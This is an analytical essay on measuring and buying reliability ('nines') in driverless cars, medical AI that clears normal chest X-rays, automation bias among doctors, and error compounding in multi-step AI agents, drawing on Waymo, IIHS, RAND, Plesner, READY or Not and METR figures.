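A driverless car can still get help from a person outside it. Waymo says its cars can contact a remote agent for more information in difficult or uncommon situations. Karpathy suspected that robotaxi companies had mostly moved the person out of passengers' sight, though he said he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo's system.

How much of the $1.50 a company saves depends on how many cars each agent can serve. In February 2026, Waymo told the US Senate that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. If an agent costs as much as a driver, the agents cost about 3.5 cents a mile, and Waymo has saved nearly all of the driver's wages. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per car and that they stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. At that ratio, removing the driver saves no labour.

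Remote agents mostly help when the software detects that it has a problem, and they add little protection against mistakes it doesn't detect. A common-cause failure can also overwhelm them. Seventy agents may be plenty for 3,000 cars with unrelated problems, but far too few when cars across a whole city have the same problem at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at the same time, the answers came late, and cars blocked junctions.

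### How many miles would prove it

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as humans. The human rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than humans would take 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

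Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove driverless cars safe before they went on sale. That was right for a test fleet of a hundred cars, but commercial fleets are now far larger. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

The 11 billion miles are needed partly because a 20% improvement is small, only 0.1 of a nine. If a car is really 80% safer, about 530 million miles are enough to show that it beats the human death rate, with the same confidence and at least the same chance of success. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total in late 2027. But Waymo keeps changing its software and adds up the miles from every version, so the result would be an average over past versions.

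### Waymo's safety record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in five of the areas where it operates:

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 1.3 |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 0.75 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 0.74 |

The 95% reduction is estimated from very few crashes. The published rates imply that Waymo had three, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. A 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from 85% to 99%. For crashes causing any injury, Waymo had about 183 compared with an expected 1,024, which gives a much narrower range of 79% to 85%.

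These intervals account only for chance, and the human benchmark is a larger source of uncertainty. NHTSA's national figure is 0.74 injured people per million miles, a fifth of Waymo's benchmark and barely above Waymo's own crash rate. There are good reasons for most of the gap between the national figure and the benchmark. Waymo counts every vehicle in a crash, and crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. It adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It also excludes freeways and gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive most.

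These adjustments all make sense, but together they raise the benchmark by 0.7 of a nine, almost as much as the gain Waymo reports. The results for serious injuries and airbags are just as favourable even though they don't include the allowance for unreported crashes, which suggests the allowance doesn't produce the improvement. However, Waymo marks a serious crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time, which matters more when the total is three.

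Waymo's driving record is too short to show much about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over the same distance, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 17% chance of one death or none. At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025. Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It argues that its cars avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and found that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

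The crashes that remain may be hard to prevent. Waymo cut injury crashes at junctions by 96% but cut front-to-rear injury crashes, which now make up almost half of its total, by only 48%. *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study, found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. If other drivers cause half of the remaining injury crashes and Waymo eliminates all the rest, it gains 0.3 of a nine.

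### Independent evidence and criticism

IIHS did its own comparison because the federal crash reports are hard to use. Companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS researchers read the reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of 736 crashes. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the rates at 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a gain of half a nine.

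Deciding which crashes people would have reported takes judgement, but if Waymo's record were really no better than the human one, the researchers would have had to leave out about 140 Waymo crashes to get their result. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

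A study of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains little of the gap, although some critics say that comparing new cars with the average human-driven car mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Nobody has a good benchmark for sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of American road deaths, so leaving out those deaths would make the human benchmark about 0.16 of a nine stricter.

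Quartz (2026) raises a different limitation, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo says its data include no appreciable snow. So although the figures are good evidence about those streets, they are weak evidence about a rural highway in winter.

The reduction in crashes also depends on which miles are counted. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. If a ride replaces a trip in someone's own car, Waymo drives almost two miles for each one it replaces, and the 82% reduction in injury crashes shrinks to about 64%. It shrinks less when a ride replaces a trip in a human-driven taxi, because those taxis also drive many empty miles.

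Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to relying on averages at all. Infobae reports his view that dashboards of total crashes can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases.

The federal crash data can't be used to calculate even an average crash rate for Tesla, because the federal order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and IIHS says only Waymo volunteers it. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began running some cars without one in January 2026. The news site Electrek counted 14 Austin crashes in the federal data up to the middle of that month, nearly all from the supervised period. Tesla had withheld its descriptions of them as confidential, so nobody can use the reports to separate serious crashes from minor ones. If 22% were serious enough to report to the police,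 that would be about three crashes, too few to estimate their rate to better than a factor of 14 even if the mileage were known.

### What it costs to wait

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing driverless cars that were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over 30 years, waiting did not save a meaningful number of lives in any scenario they tried, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

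Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year. Driverless cars could launch now, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, and improve steadily until they are 90% safer in year 11. Or they could launch in year 11, already 90% safer. In both cases, their share of all driving grows by 5 percentage points a year from launch. Waiting ten years adds just under one nine of safety at launch. Over 20 years, launching now saves 343,000 lives in this model, and waiting saves 99,000.

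Only about 64,000 of the lives saved by launching now come in the first ten years. Most of the advantage comes later, because by then driverless cars have a ten-year head start in replacing human drivers. The result is therefore sensitive to what happens after the launch:

| Change to the assumptions | Lives saved by launching now | Lives saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 343,000 | 99,000 |
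| Cars that launch later spread twice as fast | 343,000 | 198,000 |
| Early cars start 50% more dangerous than humans | 316,000 | 99,000 |
| Early cars never get more than 10% safer | 42,000 | 99,000 |
| A scandal ends the early launch after three years | 2,500 | 99,000 |

The third row is a reason to be wary of using the model to guide policy. Releasing cars that are clearly worse than human drivers comes out ahead there, despite killing an additional 4,400 people in the first four years, because the model assumes the cars will improve on schedule. The last two rows show how waiting can be better. If the only risk is a scandal, launching now is still better unless the chance of one exceeds about 70%, or about 43% if later cars would spread twice as fast.

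At today's scale, a pause would do little direct harm. Waymo estimated that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days when they drive 4 million miles a week, which comes to 46 a year. At the national fatality rate, human drivers would kill two or three people a year over that distance. A pause would lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths only if it also slowed the spread of driverless cars for many years afterwards.

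### Risk to people who didn't choose it

Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, the pedestrians around it haven't chosen to be exposed to its risks. British safety rules make a similar distinction between workers and the public. A fall in total deaths could hide a rise among one group. So far, that hasn't happened with the groups Waymo tracks. It reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. But nobody has these figures before a launch, and people outside the car bear some of the risk while they are collected.

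Public reaction to driverless cars often has little to do with their average safety record. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes protests after Waymo cars killed animals. San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder called on California lawmakers to let residents vote on whether to allow driverless cars in their communities. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

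Adkins has a point, but a strange crash can be a good reason for alarm when software caused it, because every car running the same version will probably make the same mistake in the same situation. A bizarre mistake by a human driver is little evidence of how other people will drive.

### Cruise and the school buses

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to get it out of traffic after a minor crash. It dragged her about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

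This crash would add only one injury to a table of crash rates. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, and human drivers would have had around 19 injury crashes over that distance at Waymo's benchmark rate. In April 2023, Cruise had reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in its first million driverless miles. One more crash would hardly have changed such a comparison. But it exposed a dangerous rule in every car's software, and Cruise recalled all 950 cars to change the software.

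California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise said it had tried to play the whole video for officials. It later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise never again carried passengers without a human driver. A better crash rate would not have saved the permits if the regulator no longer trusted the company's reports.

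The injury figures don't include Waymo cars' failures to stop for school buses, because nobody was hurt. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering more than 3,000 cars in December, but the district reported further violations after the update.

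Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, tens of millions of times a year by one estimate based on a survey of bus drivers, so Waymo's rate may not have been unusual. But a child who steps out from behind a bus depends on drivers following this one rule. A car can break it many times before anyone gets hurt, so the fault would not have shown up in the injury rate until a car hit a child.

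## Medical AI and the share of cases a doctor still checks

Medical software can handle the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a doctor. A hospital can therefore reduce doctors' work gradually, whereas a robotaxi company saves a safety driver's wages all at once, when it removes the driver. A hospital that wants another nine of reliability can have the software pass on more cases, which gives doctors more work.

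### Trading review for reliability

Suppose the software handles a share c of the cases alone and is right on a fraction a of those. Doctors take the remaining cases and are right on a fraction h. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

Requiring the software to be more confident before it acts alone lowers c. It also raises a, provided the software is right more often when it is more confident.

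That proviso largely determines how many cases doctors must review to reach a given safety target. Suppose the software would make 10 mistakes in 100 cases, and doctors are right 99% of the time. If 9 of the 10 mistakes are among the 30 cases the software is least sure of, giving those 30 to doctors leaves about 1.3 mistakes, which is 1.9 nines. If the software's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, doctors would have to review 97 of the 100 cases to reach the same level.

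The formula also sets a ceiling. R is an average of a and h, so it can never exceed the larger of the two.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Chest X-rays suit this approach because hospitals take many of them and a large share are normal. Schalekamp and colleagues, in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (2024), describe one way to pick out the normal ones. Their program scored each film from 0 to 100 for ten abnormalities, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs. They subtracted the highest score from 100 and counted the film as normal if the result was above a threshold. A hospital could let the program clear such films, meaning it reports them as normal and no radiologist reads them.

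In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Louis Plesner and colleagues tested a commercial program on chest X-rays taken at four Danish hospitals over twelve days in January 2020. Two radiologists judged 1,231 of the 1,961 X-rays abnormal and 730 normal, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). The table below applies the percentages in AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* to those counts. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that a human or software reader recognizes as abnormal.

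| Reader | Sensitivity | Nines | Abnormal films missed | Normal films cleared | Films left for radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, loose threshold | 98% | 1.7 | 25 | 385 (52.7%) | 1,551 |
| Software, medium threshold | 99% | 2.0 | 12 | 344 (47.1%) | 1,605 |
| Software, strict threshold | 99.9% | 3.0 | 1 | 179 (24.5%) | 1,781 |
| Radiologists' original reports | 87.2% | 0.9 | 158 | None | 1,961 |

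Going from 98% to 99% returns 54 films to the radiologists, 13 of them abnormal, so radiologists read about four films for each abnormal one. Going from 99% to 99.9% returns 176 films, 11 of them abnormal, or 16 films for each abnormal one. If a reading cost $10, recovering each additional abnormal film would cost about $40 in the first step and $160 in the second.

However, the step from 98% to 99% is only 0.3 of a nine, so both steps return about 180 films to doctors per nine gained, or 9% of the total. Over this short range, the number of films returned per nine is nearly constant, like the cost per nine of Dutch sea dikes. This can't continue for long, because the strict threshold clears only 180 films, and another nine at the same rate would return nearly all of them.

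The third nine is also poorly established. The software missed one film in 1,231, and with so few misses, the true sensitivity could be as low as 99.5%, or 2.3 nines. Plesner's team appears to have set the thresholds on the same films it used to score the software, which tends to inflate the result.

At all three thresholds, the software missed far fewer abnormal films than the radiologists had. Further nines in the software would have limited benefit for patients, because radiologists would still read most of the abnormal films. If radiologists kept missing 158 abnormal films, the total missed would be at most 170 with the software clearing films at the 99% threshold, and at most 159 at the 99.9% threshold. Moving from the 99% to the 99.9% threshold would require radiologists to read 176 more films and would gain the hospital 0.03 of a nine.

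The share of films a program can clear also varies widely between tests. In an earlier study by Plesner's group, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), software recognized 99.1% of abnormal films, compared with 72.3% for radiologists' reports. But it could clear only 28% of the normal films, or 7.8% of all films.

### Trials and approvals in 2025 and 2026

European approval came before most of this evidence. In 2022, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*, ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, became the first to obtain Class IIb certification for autonomous chest X-ray analysis. In June 2025, Oxipit (2025) announced a pilot of ChestLink at Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital trust. Sectra, a medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026.

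Other recent projects have kept radiologists in the process. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a programme at a Singapore clinic in which a family doctor can act at once on a film that the software classifies as normal, but a radiologist still reports on it by the next day. The patient gets a quick answer, but the clinic saves no radiologist time. In the randomized trial in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), which covered 93,326 films at five British hospital trusts, the software only moved suspicious films to the front of the queue.

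The largest recent British test of software for clearing chest X-rays as normal was a silent trial, in which the software runs in the background and doesn't affect anyone's care. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a program on 63,083 X-rays at five hospital sites over a year. It classified 12,422 of them, about a fifth, as normal. Experts reviewed the X-rays on which the software's result differed from the radiologists' and found 31 clinically significant misses.

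Storey and colleagues put the rate of such misses at 0.05%, or 3.3 nines. But they divided the 31 misses by all the films, including the 50,661 that the software would have passed to a radiologist. For a patient whose film the software clears, the risk is 31 in 12,422, about 1 in 400, or 2.6 nines. The count of 31 also leaves out any finding that both the software and the radiologist missed, because only disagreements were checked.

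In AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Gefter, a radiologist, says that autonomous software would need reliable, continuous checks for drift (a loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change), and that such checks do not yet exist. Gefter accepts that AI does well at narrow tasks such as identifying normal films. Writing whole reports is much harder. At a debate that RSNA covered in February 2026, a speaker, Hong, described a comparison of four generative models. Depending on the model, 28% to 67% of the reports were acceptable, and 5% to 55% contained invented findings.

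### Which findings and which patients

Two readers with the same sensitivity can differ in how serious their misses are. When Plesner's team loosened the software's threshold until it missed as many films as the radiologists had, 2.2% of its readings were critical misses, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists, according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*. Plesner attributes this to the radiologists' knowledge of why the patient came in, which the software lacks. One 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist sent her for a CT scan, but the software at its 98% threshold would have cleared the film.

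The software therefore needs a higher overall sensitivity than radiologists to be equally safe. Its sensitivity was higher in the Danish test, and at 98% sensitivity and above, its rate of critical misses was lower than theirs.

An overall accuracy figure can hide far more than this. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and calculated most of the counts of hits and misses from published percentages. The table combines some of these counts with the Danish results.

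| Patients | Films that were abnormal | Sensitivity | Normal films cleared | Cleared films that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals, medium threshold | 63% | 99% | 47% | 1 in 30 |
| East Kent hospitals and practices, Britain | 50% | 99.4% | 79% | 1 in 130 |
| Dutch hospitals | 13% | 92.0% | 60% | 1 in 49 |
| South Korean health checks | 11% | 97.2% | 48% | 1 in 140 |
| Visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 96.2% | 73% | 1 in 1,250 |
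| General population in India | 0.3% | 66.7% | Nearly 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

The Indian software classified 99.9% of about a million films correctly, which is three nines of accuracy, but it missed a third of the abnormal ones. Only 0.3% of the films were abnormal, so a program that labeled every film normal would have been 99.7% accurate.

The last column depends heavily on how many of the patients are ill. Among people whose films the software cleared, visa applicants were about 40 times less likely to have an abnormality than Danish hospital patients, even though the Danish software had the higher sensitivity. A threshold that is safe for health checks may therefore be unsafe in a hospital. Vasilev and colleagues also found better results in general populations, with a pooled sensitivity of 99.9%, compared with 96.2% for hospital patients. The 99.9% figure is hard to believe, because two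 of the three general-population studies reported 97.2% and 66.7%. The third, the reviewers' own study in Russia, reported 290 misses and no false alarms in 575,549 films. The reviewers conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use.

### How review rises with the target

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between reliability and review for AI agents, which are programs that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services, and others are at two American universities. A method that makes deployment depend on careful evaluation suits Scale AI's business, though the results are not especially flattering to any of the agents.

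Sixteen agent systems answered the same 750 questions about patients' records. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent finds the relevant test results and applies the clinical definition. It then answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and gives its confidence as a percentage.

For each system, Chatrath and colleagues use half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold, and every answer below it goes to a doctor. Each review costs the same, so the cheapest policy sends the fewest cases to doctors while keeping R at the target. When choosing the threshold, they require R to exceed the target by five percentage points, because a threshold that only just works on one set of cases often fails on the next. They then test the fixed threshold on the other 375 cases. The policy qualifies only if the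 lower 95% confidence bound for R meets the target. Across the systems and targets they tried, 95% of policies qualified with the five-point margin and 46% without it.

GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases used to choose the thresholds and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, a difference of one case. But for the models to qualify at a target of 76%, doctors had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. If a review costs $50, choosing Sonnet 5 saves an average of $4.80 per case.

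The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, Sonnet 5 is more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. But the two may be less evenly matched in accuracy than they look, because the breakdown by type of answer implies that on the other 375 cases, Sonnet 5 was right about 75% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 69%.

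Review rises quickly as the target gets stricter:

| System | Right without review | Reviewed at 71% target | Reviewed at 76% target | Reviewed at 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 1.9% | 21.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 12.5% (did not qualify) | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |
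| Average of all 16 | 70.7% | 24% | 42% | 64% |

All of these targets are below one nine. A target of 71% is 0.54 of a nine, 76% is 0.62 and 80% is 0.70. Raising the target from 71% to 80% adds 0.16 of a nine and sends another 40% of cases to doctors on average. At 85%, doctors must review more than 90% of cases for every system.

Chatrath and colleagues assume that doctors are right 90% of the time. No system matched that, even on the cases it was surest of, so reaching one full nine would require doctors to review every case. On the half of cases where each system was most confident, the best systems were right 83.7% of the time. Across all the targets the researchers tried, the average share of cases under review would fall from 53% to 39% if doctors were always right, and rise to 76% if they were right only 80% of the time.

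Some systems also report their confidence too coarsely for this method to work well. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so at the 76% target the only workable threshold was one that sent every case to a doctor.

The agents' confidence was a poor guide to which kinds of answer were wrong. Their "yes" answers were right 86% of the time and their "no" answers 66% of the time, but their average confidence was 89% for both. If the question is whether a scan injured a patient, a wrong "no" means the injury is missed. When the agents called a case medically ambiguous, or "indeterminate", they were right only 34% of the time, with an average confidence of 80%. Sending every "indeterminate" answer to a doctor required slightly fewer reviews on average than relying on confidence alone (49% of cases instead of 53%), although Chatrath and colleagues had expected it to waste reviews.

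### When the doctor has seen the machine's answer

In many hospitals the doctor checks the software's answer instead of taking over the case. If the two erred independently, software that misses 2% of abnormal films and a radiologist who misses 12.8% would both miss the same film in 0.26% of abnormal cases, so the radiologist's check would add 0.9 of a nine.

Software and radiologists make some of the same mistakes because certain films are hard to read. In Plesner's test, the software missed a faint rib fracture at every threshold, and the radiologist's report had missed it too. Most of the misses in Storey and colleagues' trial involved subtle or overlapping findings.

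Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, makes the overlap much worse. A single wrong answer then defeats both safeguards, like a common-cause failure in an aircraft. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes the clearest experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists were shown ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

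| Radiologists' experience | Right when the advice was right | Right when the advice was wrong | Nines the check adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.10 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.12 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.26 |

The last column follows from the share of the AI's mistakes that each group corrected. If the radiologists had been right about 80% of the time regardless of the AI's advice, their check would have added 0.7 of a nine. The AI was fictional and its 30% error rate was very high, so these figures may not apply to real software. Also, not every wrong rating is a missed cancer.

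Other experiments found weaker effects. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. They caught the other three-quarters, so their check added 0.6 of a nine. The false diagnosis led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025), participants interpreted radiographic examinations before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the advice improves average accuracy unless it is wrong more than about three-quarters of the time. But it can raise average accuracy and still harm patients who are ill. Students in the experiment gained 4.4 points overall but lost 3.4 points on the examinations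 that showed disease.

According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed an AI system's wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. AI advice can also make doctors more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) found that when trainee radiologists changed their confidence in a rating but not the rating itself, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement.

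This matters for Chatrath and colleagues' results because they assumed the doctors' 90% success rate rather than measuring it. By their figures, the agents were wrong on roughly 45% of the cases that went to doctors at the 76% target. Suppose the doctors see the agent's answer, and are right 90% of the time when it is right but only 45.5% of the time when it is wrong, which was the very experienced radiologists' rate in the mammogram experiment. Their overall success rate on these cases would then be about 70%. Sonnet 5 would still qualify, since it requires a success rate of at least 67.7%, but GPT-5.4, which requires 80.5%, would not. Neither would qualify with the less experienced radiologists' success rates.

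Instead of assuming 90%, a hospital could score its own doctors on a sample of the cases the agent passes to them. A cautious hospital would use the lower end of the resulting estimate.

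## AI agents on tasks with many steps

The medical agents answered one question at a time, and a doctor could take over any answer that looked doubtful. Companies also want agents to do longer jobs unattended, such as repairing a program or handling a purchase from order to payment. These jobs have many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. An agent therefore needs more nines on each step than its user needs on the whole job.

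### How failure compounds

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes E steps without a mistake with probability pᴱ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore completes a 100-step task without a mistake 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 36.6% of the time, compared with 0.6% for an agent that gets 95% right.

The same formula gives the reliability each step needs. For a 99% chance of completing 100 steps, p has to be 0.99^(1/100) ≈ 0.9999, or one mistake in about 9,950 steps. Two nines for the whole task therefore require four nines per step, because a failure is about 100 times as likely over 100 steps as over one, which removes two nines.

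| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step | Success at 99.99% per step | Mistakes allowed for a 99% result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 1 in 995 steps |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 1 in 9,950 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 90.5% | 1 in 99,500 steps |

Real steps are seldom independent, so multiplying their success probabilities can underestimate how often an agent completes a task correctly. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) built a simple simulated agent from a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases. The agent takes whichever step was most common in the records, and hands the case to a person when the situation is rare, unpredictable or involves a lot of money. At one setting, multiplying the step probabilities predicted that 35.4% of cases would finish without an uncaught mistake, but 45.2% did. Once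 a purchase follows the standard route, its later steps are easier to get right.

Compounding still matters a great deal in those records. Under one version of the hand-over rule, the agent could act alone on 72.2% of steps, but only 49.6% of purchases went from start to finish without a person. Under a stricter version, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%.

### Checkpoints and self-correction

A person can stop mistakes from piling up by checking the work partway through. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives a formula for how many steps the agent can take between checks:

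k = ⌊log R / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. In the formula, R applies to each stretch between two checks, although Liang describes it as the reliability of the whole task. With p = 99% and R = 80% (the value in Liang's simulation), log R / log p is 22.2, so someone has to check every 22 steps. About one stretch in five will contain a mistake for that person to find and fix. If R has to be 99%, the person must check every step.

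Each additional nine of reliability per step makes the interval about ten times longer, from 22 steps to 223 and then 2,231. Liang cites Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work, and concludes that longer intervals take a lot of work to achieve. I interpret the same numbers more hopefully.

If each equal amount of work cuts the number of checks tenfold, checks soon become rare. But for any fixed p, a task twice as long needs twice as many checks.

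An agent that can detect and repair its own mistakes needs fewer checks. If it repairs a share r of them, the chance of an uncorrected mistake per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). With r = 80%, an agent that is right on 99% of steps becomes as reliable as one that is right on 99.8%. Its success rate over 100 steps rises from 36.6% to 81.9%, and the interval between checks grows from 22 steps to 111. Repairing 90% of mistakes adds exactly one nine to the reliability of each step.

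Self-correction works best when a mistake is easy to see and undo. A coding agent can see from a failed test that something is wrong, but an agent that has misread its instructions may misread them again when it reviews its work. An agent also can't reverse a payment after the money has gone.

Liang also simulated how much human effort each step takes, where one unit is the effort of specifying one unfamiliar decision. Replacing a weaker agent with a more accurate one that repairs 80% of its own mistakes cut the effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per step. The effort spent correcting mistakes fell from 0.49 to 0.04 units. Most of the remaining effort, 0.30 units, went into telling the agent what to do, which self-correction doesn't reduce.

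In both cases, doubling the task's length doubled the effort. The simulation can't confirm that this holds for real work, because Liang's assumptions already imply it. Liang thinks agents that learn during a task are the most likely exception.

### Ord's half-life model

Counting steps is awkward because a step can be as small as a keystroke or as large as a whole subtask, but a task can also be measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, timed experts on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. They fitted a curve of each agent's success rate against the human time, and defined the agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This horizon was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's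 o3, and the best agents' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

METR uses a 50% success rate because it is the easiest to estimate, but few people would leave an agent unattended if it failed half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a way to work out the horizon at other success rates. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

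The horizons at any two success rates p and q have the ratio ln(p)/ln(q), which gives these results relative to the 50% horizon:

| Required success rate | Achievable task length | If the 50% horizon is 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 97 minutes |
| 90% | 1/7 | 46 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 26 seconds |

Each nine after that divides the task length by ten again. If horizons double every seven months, they grow tenfold in about 23 months, so an agent gains roughly one nine every two years on tasks of a fixed length. If they doubled every four months, it would gain one every 13 months.

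### Testing the model on METR's figures

METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about 1/4, which Ord considered close enough to the half-life model's prediction of about 1/3, given the noise in the data. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, fits the prediction much worse. On METR's original task suite, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 1/11. The half-life model predicts 93 minutes at 80%.

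Some of this gap could be chance. METR (2026) warned that the true 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 might be 3.5 or 6.5 hours, because the suite had too few tasks hard enough for it. If the 27-minute figure were right, the ratio would be between 1/8 and 1/14.

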